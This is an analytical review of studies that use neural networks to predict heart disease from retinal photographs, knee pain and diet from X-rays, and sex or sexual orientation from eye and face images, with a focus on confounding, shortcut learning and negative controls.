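| Study | Patients | Known factors | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellor and colleagues | Type 2 diabetes, 38,730 events | Clinical risk factors | 0.709 | 0.711 |
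| Mellor and colleagues | Type 1 diabetes, 2,072 events | Clinical risk factors | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Tseng and colleagues | 45,473 people not taking statins, 11 years | QRISK3 | 0.682 | 0.696 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 24,612 people, 12.5 years, 2,428 events | Health score, age, sex, social factors | 0.709 | 0.711 |

In the Scottish data, the photograph almost certainly contains some information beyond the clinical factors. Among people with type 2 diabetes, each standard deviation increase in the image score was associated with a 16% higher rate of disease after adjustment for those factors, and this association is extremely unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 4 × 10⁻³³). But the information hardly improves prediction. Under the bell-curve assumption, an independent score with an association of this size should raise an AUC of 0.709 only to about 0.712, close to what Mellor and colleagues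 found. To reach 0.75, the score would have to be associated with about 70% higher risk per standard deviation.

Tseng and colleagues' gain of 0.014 is several times larger, and it reached 0.023 among people aged 40 to 64, but part of it may come from age. The average ages in their low-, moderate- and high-risk groups were 51, 60 and 64, and the share of men rose from 34% to 69% across these groups. QRISK3 already includes age and sex, but with weights fitted to other patients. Those weights may be wrong for UK Biobank, whose volunteers are healthier than average, and an image score that tracks age could help correct them.

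One of Tseng and colleagues' own results suggests that this happened. The image score combined with age and sex had a C-statistic of 0.699, slightly better than the 0.696 for the image score combined with QRISK3. The combination with QRISK3 should have done better, because QRISK3 also includes blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and medical history. The paper lacks the obvious comparison, a model with only age and sex fitted to the same people. Zhao and colleagues did fit age and sex afresh in UK Biobank, and their image score added almost nothing, but theirs was a different score and may be a worse one.

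The reclassification results are modest too. Zhao and colleagues report a continuous NRI of 0.039 for cardiovascular events, and Tseng and colleagues report 0.133 for people not taking statins. As the example shows, neither figure measures how many patients would receive different treatment.

Rudnicka, Welikala and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled retinal vasculometry for prediction of circulatory mortality*, instead used software that measures named features of the blood vessels, such as their width and how much they twist. They built prediction models on about 65,000 UK Biobank participants, followed for a median of 7.7 years, and tested them on another 5,862 people in Norfolk. Adding the vessel measurements to the Framingham scores, an older set of risk calculators, did not improve predictions of stroke or heart attack in either group. If deep networks do add predictive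 information, it may come from something other than these familiar features.

The Norfolk data also provide a rare test of calibration at a new site. Rudnicka and colleagues report the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. For stroke in women, a model using vessel measurements, age, smoking and medical history had a slope of 0.78, compared with 0.94 for Framingham. For heart attacks in men, the vessel model's slope was closer to 1, at 0.91 compared with 1.57. The margins of error are wide, and neither method was consistently better calibrated.

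### Retinal age and its genetics

Newer work often uses foundation models, large networks that learn general patterns from many images before researchers adapt them to particular tasks. *From retina to heart* cites AUCs of about 0.73 to 0.80 when one of them, RETFound, predicts heart attack, stroke and heart failure. These are higher than Poplin and colleagues' 0.70, but they have the same weakness, because the newer network may simply estimate age more accurately.

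Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, dealt with this problem by subtracting age. They adapted RETFound to predict age in 71,343 UK Biobank participants, with an average error of 2.85 years. A person whose retina looks older than they are has a positive "retinal age gap". The team adjusted the gap so that it did not correlate with actual age, then tested whether it predicted disease after accounting for blood pressure, smoking and other common risk factors.

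The retinal age gap was weakly associated with risk. Each standard deviation increase in the gap was associated with a 3% to 20% higher risk, depending on the outcome. Adding the gap significantly improved the C-statistic for death and for stroke, but not for cardiovascular disease as a whole. An earlier study, *Retinal age gap as a predictive biomarker of stroke risk*, compared a retinal-age model with a model based on ordinary risk factors. For stroke within ten years, the retinal-age model had an AUC of 0.676 and the risk-factor model had an AUC of 0.662, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

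The gap between the network's estimate and a person's actual age could come from faster ageing, but it could also come from the camera. When Trofimova and colleagues applied the network to photographs from a study in Rotterdam, it underestimated people's ages by 1.9 years on average. The researchers suggest that the Dutch participants may have been healthier or that the photographs may have differed technically.

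The gap is partly biological, since it is associated with people's genes, which a camera cannot change. The team searched the genomes of 68,137 participants and found 40 regions associated with the gap. Common genetic variants accounted for about 28% of its variation. In Rotterdam, the team could check 29 of the 40 leading variants, and seven were again significant. The two strongest were the same in both countries.

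But the second-strongest variant is in *OCA2*, a gene that affects eye pigmentation. Trofimova and colleagues acknowledge that pigmentation, colour and brightness may influence the network even though they probably have little to do with ageing. So a score can be heritable and replicate in another country while still partly measuring eye colour. Other regions are more promising because they include genes previously linked to the density of retinal blood vessels. A more direct test would be to check whether people who inherit the variants for an older-looking retina also have more heart disease.

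*Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images* (Syed, Trucco and colleagues, 2025) compared a retinal score with inherited heart risk more directly. In 1,241 Scottish patients with type 2 diabetes, the retinal score correlated at 0.66 with a standard clinical risk score but only 0.05 with a genetic score for coronary heart disease. The network seems to detect mostly age and the effects of conditions such as high blood pressure, and very little of the inherited risk that the genetic score measures.

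### Checking predictions against the future

If researchers judge a network by how well it matches an existing risk calculator, they cannot find out whether it is better than the calculator, because they count every disagreement as the network's error. The American College of Cardiology's *CLAiR System* (2026) describes a trial of this kind, led by Michael McConnell, one of Poplin's co-authors. It enrolled 874 people at ten American eye and primary care sites, and the retinal system's risk estimates correlated strongly with the standard assessment. Such a system could still be useful, because an eye examination could identify people who should have a full assessment. Poplin and colleagues cite a registry in which fewer than 30% of patients had the data that a calculator needs.

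Researchers can settle such disagreements by tracking who later has a heart attack. In *Retinal AI risk stratification and cardiovascular event yield across QRISK3 categories*, Thakur, Seo and colleagues (2026) followed 49,611 UK Biobank participants for up to ten years and recorded 3,472 cardiovascular events. They used a version of the score that Tseng and colleagues had tested. Most of the researchers on the 2026 study work for the company that makes the score. Overall, the C-statistic was 0.64 for the retinal score and 0.65 for QRISK3.

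The two methods classified 14,663 people differently. Of these, 8,215 were high-risk on the retinal score but below 10% on QRISK3, the level at which British guidelines recommend offering statins, and 7.7% of this group had an event. The other 6,448 were at 10% or above on QRISK3 but not high-risk on the retinal score, and 9.1% of them had an event. QRISK3 was therefore slightly better at identifying people at higher risk when the two methods gave different results.

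Within each band of QRISK3 risk, the event rate was 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points higher among people with a high retinal score than among the others. This suggests that the retinal score adds information to QRISK3, but the bands are wide. Someone with a QRISK3 risk of 7% is in the same band as someone with a risk of 1%, and is more likely to have a high retinal score because they are probably older. Thakur and colleagues did not test calibration or calculate an NRI, and they describe the added clinical value as modest.

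The two studies of this score also had different results on whether it would change treatment. Tseng and colleagues looked at people whose QRISK3 risk was between 7.5% and 10%. Among those not taking statins, people with a high retinal score had a ten-year risk of 11.5%, enough to qualify for treatment. In Thakur and colleagues' study, the corresponding group's risk was below 10%. Tseng and colleagues chose their cut-offs using the same participants they tested the score on, and rated only 5% of them high-risk. Thakur and colleagues used cut-offs fixed in advance and rated 37% of their participants high-risk.

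Another advantage of using a future event as the label is that nobody has treated it yet. A chest drain on an X-ray can reveal a collapsed lung because doctors have already treated it, but they haven't treated a heart attack that will happen in five years. The label also doesn't depend on a doctor's interpretation of the photograph. Labels that come from patients instead of doctors, discussed in the next section, have a similar advantage.

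But a confounder can also predict the future. In the worked example, the older and younger groups could instead be patients at two clinics, one in a poor area where 12% have heart attacks and one in a rich area where 4% do. Score X would then reflect only the clinic, like the model in the two-hospital example, yet it would predict heart attacks years ahead exactly as well as before. Researchers would discover this only if they included the clinic among the known factors.

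UK Biobank reduces this risk because its centres all used the same model of camera, though lighting and staff could still differ. *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), which presents another retinal foundation model, reduces it further by testing predictions of five-year cardiovascular disease in Birmingham after training on the other centres. The network therefore cannot have learned Birmingham's peculiarities, though it could still rely on signs of poverty or poor health care that are common to every centre.

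If retinal photographs predict heart disease better than the known risk factors do, the reason could be that they measure one of those factors, blood pressure, more accurately. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so a single reading is a poor measure of someone's usual pressure, whereas the retina's vessels may show its effects over many years. Better measurement would be useful to doctors, but it would not reveal a new sign of heart disease or an unknown cause of heart attacks.

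Syed and colleagues partly address this by using each patient's median blood pressure over three years. The retinal score still predicted events after they adjusted for the clinical risk score. But the clinical score predicted an average ten-year risk of 35%, while only 23% of the patients had an event during follow-up. Its weights may therefore not suit these patients, and the retinal score could again be correcting for age. Researchers could test this by fitting a model to the same patients using age, sex and several years of blood pressure readings, then checking whether adding the photograph improves its predictions.

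## Pain and diet from knee X-rays

Radiologists use X-rays to grade osteoarthritis, the gradual breakdown of a joint, but the grade is a poor guide to how much a knee hurts. *The discordance between clinical and radiographic knee osteoarthritis* (Bedson and Croft, 2008) reviewed earlier studies and found that the share of people with knee pain who had osteoarthritis on an X-ray ranged from 15% to 76% across studies. The share of people with osteoarthritis on an X-ray who had pain ranged from 15% to 81%.

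The rest of the pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage in the knee that the grade doesn't measure. In 2021, Emma Pierson, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues used a neural network to look for such damage. Three years later, a group at Dartmouth's hospital in New Hampshire used the same collection of X-rays to predict who avoids beer.

The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study of knee arthritis. The study enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79, 58% of them women, according to NIAMS's *Osteoarthritis Initiative*, a page from the US arthritis institute. Nearly all had painful knee arthritis or a high risk of it. They attended clinics in Baltimore, Columbus, Pittsburgh and Pawtucket, Rhode Island. Two Baltimore universities took part, which may be why some papers count four clinical centres and others five. At most visits,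 staff took one X-ray of both knees while the participant stood with them slightly bent.

### Training on patients' pain

The standard severity measure is the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4. A network trained on these grades learns to grade as radiologists do, so it misses what they overlook. Researchers developed the scale decades ago in White British populations, so it may miss causes of pain that are more common in other groups. Pierson and colleagues instead trained their network on patients' questionnaire answers, which give each knee a pain score from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (none).

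This label doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray, so the network can learn signs that radiologists ignore. It also avoids doctors' biases about whose pain to take seriously. But pain scores are noisy. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) note that a patient's score in this age group has to change by at least 20 points before one can be confident that the change isn't just measurement error.

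A pain score also depends on factors outside the knee. *Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis and Knee Pain*, a study of five racial and ethnic populations, lists genes, past experience, expectations, mood and culture among the factors that affect how people respond to pain. If one of these is related to something visible in an X-ray, such as body weight, a network can use that visible feature to predict pain without detecting joint damage. Radiologists' grades are less prone to this problem because they describe the image rather than the patient's experience.

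The team trained the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients, each of one knee at one visit, and tested it on 1,295 other patients. Its score explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grade. Both figures are low, but the researchers were mainly interested in differences between groups.

Black patients reported much more pain than the others, 97% of whom were White. To find out how much of this gap a measure of arthritis severity accounts for, the team fitted a regression that predicts pain from race and the measure together. The coefficient for race is the gap that remains between patients whose arthritis is equally severe by that measure. The team did the same for income and education.

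| Patients compared | Gap in pain score | Gap after adjusting for the grade | Gap after adjusting for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The network's score accounted for 43% of the racial gap in pain (range 33% to 56%), while the standard grade accounted for 9% (3% to 16%). Pierson and colleagues conclude that much of the extra pain comes from factors within the knee that standard grading misses. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) described the work under the heading "A Definitive Answer".

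The conclusion matters because surgery can help with damage in the joint but not with stress. Pierson and colleagues estimated that 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify for a replacement if doctors required severe pain and a high grade, and 22% if they used the network's score instead of the grade. They call this analysis speculative because they had no data on how surgeons decide.

The researchers could not tell which features of the knee the network used. Nineteen features that radiologists already score explained 73% of the variation in its output, and the rest has not been linked to any named feature.

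### The checks against confounding

Pierson and colleagues tested more alternative explanations than most studies of this kind. In several checks, they added other facts to the regression to see whether the network's score still predicted pain. The coefficient in the table is the difference in reported pain associated with a one-point difference in the score.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
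|---|---|---|
| The score only has finer steps than the grade | Divide it into five levels of the same sizes as the grades | It explained 15% of the variation in pain |
| It reweights features that radiologists know | Adjust for 19 such features | Coefficient went from 0.94 to 0.95 |
| It detects only race, income or education | Adjust for all three | Coefficient fell from 0.94 to 0.83 |
| It detects the centre, the visit or the patient's age, sex, build, injuries or habits | Adjust for all of these | Coefficient fell from 0.94 to 0.77 |
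| It relies on a cue found at one centre | Leave out each centre in training, then test there | It explained 13% of the variation on average |
| It relies on marks outside the joint | Cover small parts of the image in turn | The joint and its surroundings mattered most |

They also repeated the comparison within four bands of body-mass index, since heavier people have more knee pain and their weight probably shows in an X-ray. In every band, the network's score predicted pain better than the grade did.

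Another check followed patients over time. Among people with the same pain at the start, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain later. Their arthritis grades also worsened slightly more, by 0.07 standard deviations. The change in grades suggests that the network detects something about the joint, although heavy patients' knees may also deteriorate faster.

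### Beer and refried beans

Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth started with the same hopes as Pierson and colleagues. In a 2023 study, they trained networks on about 53,000 images of single knees, and the networks explained 14% of the variation in pain. They argued that the amount of pain an X-ray can predict is a lower limit on how much of it comes from the knee. They cropped each image to a 14-centimetre square around the joint and wrote that this kept the networks from learning artefacts specific to each site.

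Their next paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), gave a reason to worry about such artefacts. They trained a network of the same design to identify the clinical centre that an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 95% of the time. Patients and their outcomes also differed significantly between centres, so recognising the centre would help a network predict those outcomes. This does not show that the earlier cropping failed, but researchers could test whether it did by training a network to identify the centre from the cropped images.

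Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling then trained networks to predict facts about diet, which nobody would expect a knee X-ray to show. Patients had answered questions about their diet when they joined the study. The team used more than 25,000 X-rays from 4,789 patients to train one network to predict who avoids refried beans and another to predict who avoids beer (Witherspoon, 2025, *Beer, beans, and medicine*). The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

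The team had little success removing the cues, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* explains that when the team removed variables such as the clinical site or the maker of the X-ray machine, the networks found other patterns. A network could even learn the year in which an X-ray was taken. Hill therefore says "the burden of proof just goes way up" for anyone who wants to discover something new in medicine with such models.

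### How to read a negative control

Refried beans are a cleaner negative control than type of insurance was for chest X-rays. If a network predicts such a label in new patients too well for luck to explain, some confounder must connect the label to the image. The AUC then gives an idea of how much a network can gain from confounding in that collection.

In this case it can gain a lot. Suppose there are as many beer avoiders as other patients, and the network's scores follow a bell curve of the same width in each group. An AUC of 0.73 then means the scores explain about 16% of the variation in who avoids beer, the same share that Pierson and colleagues' network explained for pain. For beans, the figure is about 5%.

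Each label has its own confounders, so subtracting one figure from the other does not show that the pain network detects nothing. Beer drinking varies with sex, for example, and men's knees are larger. If 73% of beer avoiders and 43% of the other patients were women, a network that identified sex perfectly and used no other information would predict beer avoidance with an AUC of 0.65. Pain may be less closely tied to sex than beer drinking is, and more closely tied to weight.

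The example also shows that a positive result can come from the body rather than the X-ray machine, since knee size is a physical trait even though it isn't a sign of drinking beer. Beer is also an imperfect negative control because drinking a lot of it can add weight, which affects the knees. Beans are a better control in this respect, and their AUC was also lower.

The most informative negative control for the pain study would be an outcome that shares the confounders of knee pain but doesn't involve the knee. Headaches might work, because how people report them probably depends on many of the same things, such as mood, income and how readily someone complains. If Pierson and colleagues' score accounted for a large share of a racial gap in headaches, it would be hard to argue that the score measures damage in the joint.

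### What this means for the pain result

Both teams used the same X-ray collection, view of the knee and small network design, so the Dartmouth result shows that Pierson and colleagues' network had confounders available to it. The result does not show whether the network used them, as the Dartmouth team acknowledges.

Of the possible confounders, Pierson and colleagues deal best with the clinical centre. In the two-hospital example, a model that recognised only the hospital was useless within either one. When trained without the centres it was tested on, their network still explained 13% of the variation in pain. The original network explained 14% when averaged over the centres in the same way and 16% for all centres together, so recognising the centre can have contributed only a little.

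Leaving out a centre, like any external validation, can't detect reliance on cues that are the same everywhere, such as signs of a patient's weight or income. Pierson and colleagues adjusted for many such traits, including drinking habits, and the score still predicted pain. It would be surprising if the traits they missed explained all of the remaining link, but some may explain part of it, because the records describe patients as crudely as those in the chest X-ray studies did.

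As with the retina, the heatmaps add little, because the knees are the only anatomy in the picture and almost any network would respond to them.

The claim about race needs stronger evidence than the claim about pain. In this kind of regression, the reduction in the racial gap equals the score's coefficient times the difference between the two groups' average scores. The gap fell by 4.5 points, so the network must have scored Black patients' knees about 5 points worse on average. Those knees may have been more damaged. The network may also have detected that the patients were Black, or had some trait more common among Black patients, and predicted more pain for that reason.

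The check that adjusts for race does not distinguish between these explanations. Suppose Black patients' knees are no more damaged than anyone else's, and a network predicts pain correctly from the damage but then lowers the score by 4.5 points whenever it recognises a Black patient. Adjusting for this score would shrink the gap from 10.6 to 6.1, as in the study, even though none of the gap comes from the knee. The score would also pass the check, because it still predicts pain among patients of the same race. If the predictions based on damage had a standard deviation of 6 points, adjusting for race would lower the score's coefficient only from about 1.1 to 1.0. In the study, adjusting for race, income and education lowered it from 0.94 to 0.83.

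Recognising race could explain the full 43% reduction only if the network's AUC for race were about 0.9. This estimate uses the 16% share of Black patients and bell-curve assumptions. It also assumes that the network minimises its errors, and so lowers each score by 10.6 points times the probability, judging from the image, that the patient is Black. Gichoya and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.91 with X-rays of the neck, so 0.9 is not impossible, but they trained their networks to predict race. When Glocker and colleagues looked for race in the features of chest X-ray models trained on disease, the AUC was about 0.78. At that level, recognising race would account for about 16% of the gap. A race shortcut could therefore be responsible for a good part of the result, but probably not all of it.

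Another of Pierson and colleagues' experiments helps narrow this down, though they ran it for a different purpose. They trained one network on data without any Black patients and others on equally large datasets that included them. The networks trained on the mixed data accounted for about 44% of the racial gap, 4.9 times as much as the grade did, while the one trained without Black patients accounted for about 21%, or 2.3 times as much as the grade. The team takes this as evidence that diverse training data helps a network find causes of pain that are common in Black patients.

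A shortcut would produce the same difference. A network that has never trained on Black patients' X-rays cannot learn that they report more pain, so recognising them would not improve its predictions. The 21% is the safer estimate because a direct race shortcut cannot explain it. It may still include some confounding, for example if the network learned from White patients that heavier people have more pain and then applied this to Black patients.

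Some patients also had MRI scans, which show cartilage and other soft tissue much better than X-rays do. Among these patients, the network's score accounted for 52% of the racial gap, while a summary of radiologists' MRI readings accounted for only 2%. Pierson and colleagues present this as a sign that their result doesn't depend on one measure of severity. But if hidden knee damage causes so much of the gap, one might expect the MRI scans to show more of it. Still, the summary could easily have missed real differences, because it reduced each scan to ten yes-or-no answers and covered only 22% of the observations.

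### Testing the score on new patients

One next step is to test the score outside the Osteoarthritis Initiative, as Pierson and colleagues recommend. The Multicenter Osteoarthritis Study followed 3,026 older Americans from two clinical centres, according to UCSF's *Multicenter Osteoarthritis Study Overview and Objectives*. Emory University has also released knee X-rays in the *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset* (2024). Testing the score on these datasets would show whether it depends on how the original study took its X-rays, but not whether it depends on race or weight.

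Researchers can also balance a test set so that patients with and without severe pain have the same mix of weights, ages, incomes and machines. *Who Is the Surgeon Now?*, a 2026 review of AI in orthopaedics, describes a model that appeared to detect hip fractures but relied on facts about the patients and their care. Its performance collapsed once researchers balanced those facts. Balancing works only for recorded confounders, but it would be easy to try on the pain score.

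*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) studies the racial gap using electronic health records and clusters of similar patients. This could help explain who has more pain, but it doesn't test what a network detects in an X-ray.

Training and testing a model only on images from one centre, one machine and one year would remove most of the cues the Dartmouth team found about how the images were taken. If the racial gap still shrank as much as in the full data, the X-ray machines could hardly be the reason. This test would not rule out differences between patients as an explanation.

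### Comparing a patient's two knees

Researchers could take patients with one painful knee and one painless knee, and count how often the network gives the painful one the worse score. Both knees belong to the same person, so race, income, mood, weight and beer drinking are the same. In this collection, both knees also appear in the same X-ray, so the centre, machine and year are the same too. A network that detects only facts about the patient or the clinic would therefore be right half the time.

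Arthritis researchers already use this design. *Association between radiographic features of knee osteoarthritis and pain* (2009) compares radiologists' grades of the two knees in people who have more pain in one knee than the other. *Co-existing patterns of MRI lesions were differentially associated with knee pain* (Liu, Lane and colleagues, 2020) makes the same comparison using damage on MRI scans.

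The Osteoarthritis Initiative contains a small group that is ideal for this purpose. *Clinical evaluation of fully automated thigh muscle and adipose tissue segmentation* describes 48 participants who had frequent pain in one knee, none in the other, and the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade in both. If a network that had not trained on any of these participants gave the painful knee the worse score in at least 32 of them, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the network would be detecting something about the knee that the grade misses.

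Such a result would still leave some doubt about cause and effect. People with a sore knee may put less weight on it or bend it differently, which could change how it looks on the X-ray. The network would then be detecting a consequence of the pain, and an operation to remove the supposed damage might not relieve it.

It would also not establish the 43%, which concerns differences between people. A network could be good at picking the painful knee and still give all Black patients worse scores for a reason unrelated to damage. To address this, researchers could train a new network to score each of a patient's knees separately, using only the difference between the scores to predict how much more one knee hurts than the other. Recognising race, weight or the clinical centre would not directly help, because each affects both scores equally and cancels out. The researchers could then calculate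 how much of the racial gap in pain the new score accounts for. If the figure stayed near 43%, it would strongly support Pierson and colleagues' conclusion that the missing explanation is in the knee.

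## Sex and sexual orientation from photographs of eyes and faces

The confounders so far have mostly come from clinics and patients' circumstances. People can also add a cue to a photograph themselves by wearing make-up, growing a beard or holding the camera at a certain angle. Eye doctors half-jokingly suggested that networks can tell sex from the retina because of mascara. Mascara turned out to be a serious explanation for how networks tell sex from close-up images of the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil.

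### Iris texture or mascara

Iris scanners identify people by the fine texture of the iris. From 2007, several groups reported that software could also tell a person's sex from this texture, with accuracies of up to 97%, but nobody described how men's and women's irises differ. *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?* (Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer, 2017) checked the claim on near-infrared images of 750 men and 750 women.

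A separate problem from make-up was that some of the earlier studies trained and tested their software on different images of the same people, so it could recognise a person and reuse the sex it had learned for them. Kuehlkamp and colleagues got an average accuracy of 77% when the same people could appear in both the training and test sets, and 61% when everyone in the test set was new.

They then checked the images for mascara and eyeliner, and found them in just over 60% of the women's images and none of the men's. Make-up darkens an image. A simple brightness cut-off distinguished men from women with make-up more than 60% of the time, but did no better than guessing (about 50%) for women without make-up. Neural networks given the whole eye were about 80% accurate. Accuracy rose to 88% when all the women in the training images wore make-up, and fell when none of them did.

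Make-up alone could account for the 80% accuracy. A model that classified everyone with make-up as a woman and everyone else as a man would be right about all of the men and 60% of the women, or 80% of people overall. This doesn't prove that the networks relied on make-up, but it means their accuracy isn't evidence of any other difference between men's and women's eyes.

Isolating the iris in a photograph does not fully remove the effect of make-up. The software that does this also produces a mask, which marks where eyelids and lashes cover the iris. Any lashes the software misses stay in the picture, where mascara makes them darker, while those it detects make the mask bigger. Kuehlkamp and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no iris texture, and it predicted sex with about 60% accuracy, similar to networks trained on the iris itself.

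*Predicting Gender From Iris Texture May Be Harder Than It Seems* (Kuehlkamp and Bowyer, 2018) repeated the comparison with 6,240 images of 2,005 people. The best network was 81% accurate with the whole eye region and 63% with the iris alone. A simpler model reached 61% using 18 measurements, such as the position, size and brightness of the iris, so the texture added very little. Any difference in texture between the sexes must be hard to detect with these methods.

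The rest of the eye region may still contain biological cues to sex. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer cite a study in which eyebrows alone predicted sex with 80% to 95% accuracy. But eyebrows differ because of both how they grow and how people pluck them.

### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

In a 2018 study, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski claimed to predict sexual orientation from faces. They used 35,326 photographs of white Americans from public dating profiles. An existing face-recognition network, VGG-Face, turned each face into 4,096 numbers, and a simple statistical model used a condensed version of these numbers to predict whether the person was gay or straight. With one photograph per person, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five photographs, it rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women.

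The model clearly beat the judges, but it had learned from thousands of labeled faces. Judges with similar practice might have done better, as ophthalmologists did with retinal photographs after 15 minutes of training.

On average, the men whom the model rated most likely to be gay had more feminine faces, with narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads, and the women it rated most likely to be gay had more masculine faces. Wang and Kosinski said this fits prenatal hormone theory, the theory that unusual levels of male sex hormones in the womb affect both the face and later sexual orientation.

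In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell replied that the model could be detecting how people present themselves. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions. Straight women were more likely to wear eyeshadow, and gay men and women were more likely to wear glasses and to like how they looked in them. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache.

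In pairs of one lesbian and one straight woman, a rule based only on eyeshadow correctly identified which was which 63% of the time. Adding six more survey questions about things like lipstick, hair length and working outdoors raised this to 70%, almost the same as the 71% that Wang and Kosinski's model achieved from a photograph. Lesbian women in the survey were also more likely to be very tall, but guessing by height was right only 51% of the time.

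Proxies in the records predicted race much less accurately than chest X-rays did, whereas seven survey answers predict women's sexual orientation almost as accurately as photographs do. Self-presentation could therefore be enough to explain the result for women, but the survey doesn't show that the model used it, because the people surveyed were not the people in the photographs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues don't report a comparable figure for men, whose orientation the model predicted more accurately.

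Wang and Kosinski's model distinguished gay from straight men with an AUC of 0.75 using only the outline of the face, which seems harder to change than eyeshadow. But the apparent shape of a face also depends on the height of the camera. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller. Straight men's faces differed from gay men's in the same ways in the study, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that straight men tend to hold the camera lower. They inferred this partly from how visible the nostrils were in the averaged faces, and did not measure the angles of the individual photographs.

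### Repeating the study

*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) tested several of these explanations on 20,910 dating photographs of people from many countries. One model used VGG-Face in the same way as the original study. Another used only the positions of 83 landmarks on the face. A third used the photograph shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels, which leaves 25 coloured squares and no recognisable features. The table shows AUCs for predictions from a single photograph.

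| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski's model | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Human judges in the same study | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Leuner, VGG-Face | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner, facial landmarks | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Leuner, 5 × 5 pixels | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The coloured squares did as well as the landmarks, so colour and brightness are about as informative as the measured shape of the face. Beards and glasses mattered little for men, since the AUC was still 0.67 when Leuner balanced either one between gay and straight men.

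Leuner also concludes that head angle is not correlated with sexual orientation, but the largest correlation, for how far men tilt their heads to the side, is 0.16. Under the usual assumption of a normal distribution, this gives an AUC of about 0.59, which is substantial given that the full network reaches only 0.68.

A bigger problem is that Leuner's data resembles the two-hospital example. All the straight people came from one dating site, while more than 90% of the photographs of gay people that Leuner downloaded came from two others, one for men and one for women. If the final dataset kept those proportions, a model that recognised only the site would have an AUC of about 0.95. The models scored much lower, so they were not recognising the site reliably. But sites may compress or process photographs differently, as Leuner notes, and this could explain some of the models' success with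 25 coloured squares.

### The authors' answer and a second replication

Kosinski and Wang answer their critics in a note with the same title as their paper, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*. They agree that gay and straight people differ in grooming, but argue that the model also uses the face itself. VGG-Face was built to recognise the same person in different pictures, so they expect it to rely on features that don't change. The model did about as well on photographs from Facebook, and heatmaps highlighted the face and not the background.

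None of these arguments rules out self-presentation, because people choose their Facebook photographs too. VGG-Face's output also depends on pose and expression more than its purpose suggests. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe tests by Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, in which simple classifiers using this output distinguished happy from neutral faces 92% of the time and identified faces turned to the right with no errors in 576 images.

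Kosinski and Wang also say that the fit with hormone theory supports the classifier's validity, though they accept that it does not prove the theory. This support is weak, because differences in camera angle would make jaws, noses and foreheads appear to differ in the same ways.

The best evidence about the background comes from a second replication. For *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), Dawei Wang collected photographs of 5,124 men and 10,340 women from one American dating site, with equal numbers of gay and straight people of matching ages. With VGG-Face, as before, the average AUC was 0.66 for men and 0.70 for women. Twelve measures of expression, head angle, glasses and open eyes alone gave AUCs of 0.55 for men and 0.61 for women.

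Dawei Wang then covered the centre of every photograph with a larger and larger rectangle, retraining the statistical model each time. Predictions were still better than chance when only 3.3% of the image remained, a frame about two pixels wide. The dissertation calls the effects at this and other stages large or huge, but that can't be right. The effect sizes it gives with half the image covered would correspond to AUCs of about 0.88 for men and 0.95 for women, far above those for the uncovered photographs. The result shows that the edge of the picture contains some information about sexual orientation, but not that it contains much. Because Wang retrained the model each time, the result also doesn't show that the original model used the edge.

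Wang and Kosinski noticed that straight men's faces looked darker and suggested that testosterone darkens the skin. In another test, Dawei Wang measured the brightness of the face and the background separately, and found that gay men's photographs were brighter in both, by about the same amount. Testosterone can't explain the difference in the backgrounds. The published article, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), reports that even three numbers, the average brightness of red, green and blue, predicted sexual orientation better than chance.

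Kosinski and Wang list both replications as successful. The replications confirm that dating photographs contain information about sexual orientation, but neither came close to an AUC of 0.81 for men from a single photograph. They also give the biological claim little support, since they show that some of this information is unrelated to face shape and offer no way to isolate the shape.

### Photographs taken under the same conditions

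Researchers could separate the two explanations by photographing everyone themselves, with the same camera, lighting, angle and expression, and without make-up or glasses. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say earlier studies of this kind found that human judges do no better than chance with well-controlled photographs. Kosinski and Wang say that people in earlier studies who judged standardised laboratory photographs did about as well as the judges in their own study.

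*Shape differences between the faces of homosexual and heterosexual men* reports direct measurements of men's faces, which differed in shape between the two groups. The gay men had relatively wide, short faces, smaller and shorter noses, and rather massive jaws, whereas Wang and Kosinski reported that gay men had longer noses and narrower jaws. There may be a real difference in face shape, but this study does not support the one that Wang and Kosinski linked to hormones. A network trained on standardised photographs would better estimate how much face shape reveals, although weight, tanning and eyebrow plucking would still vary.

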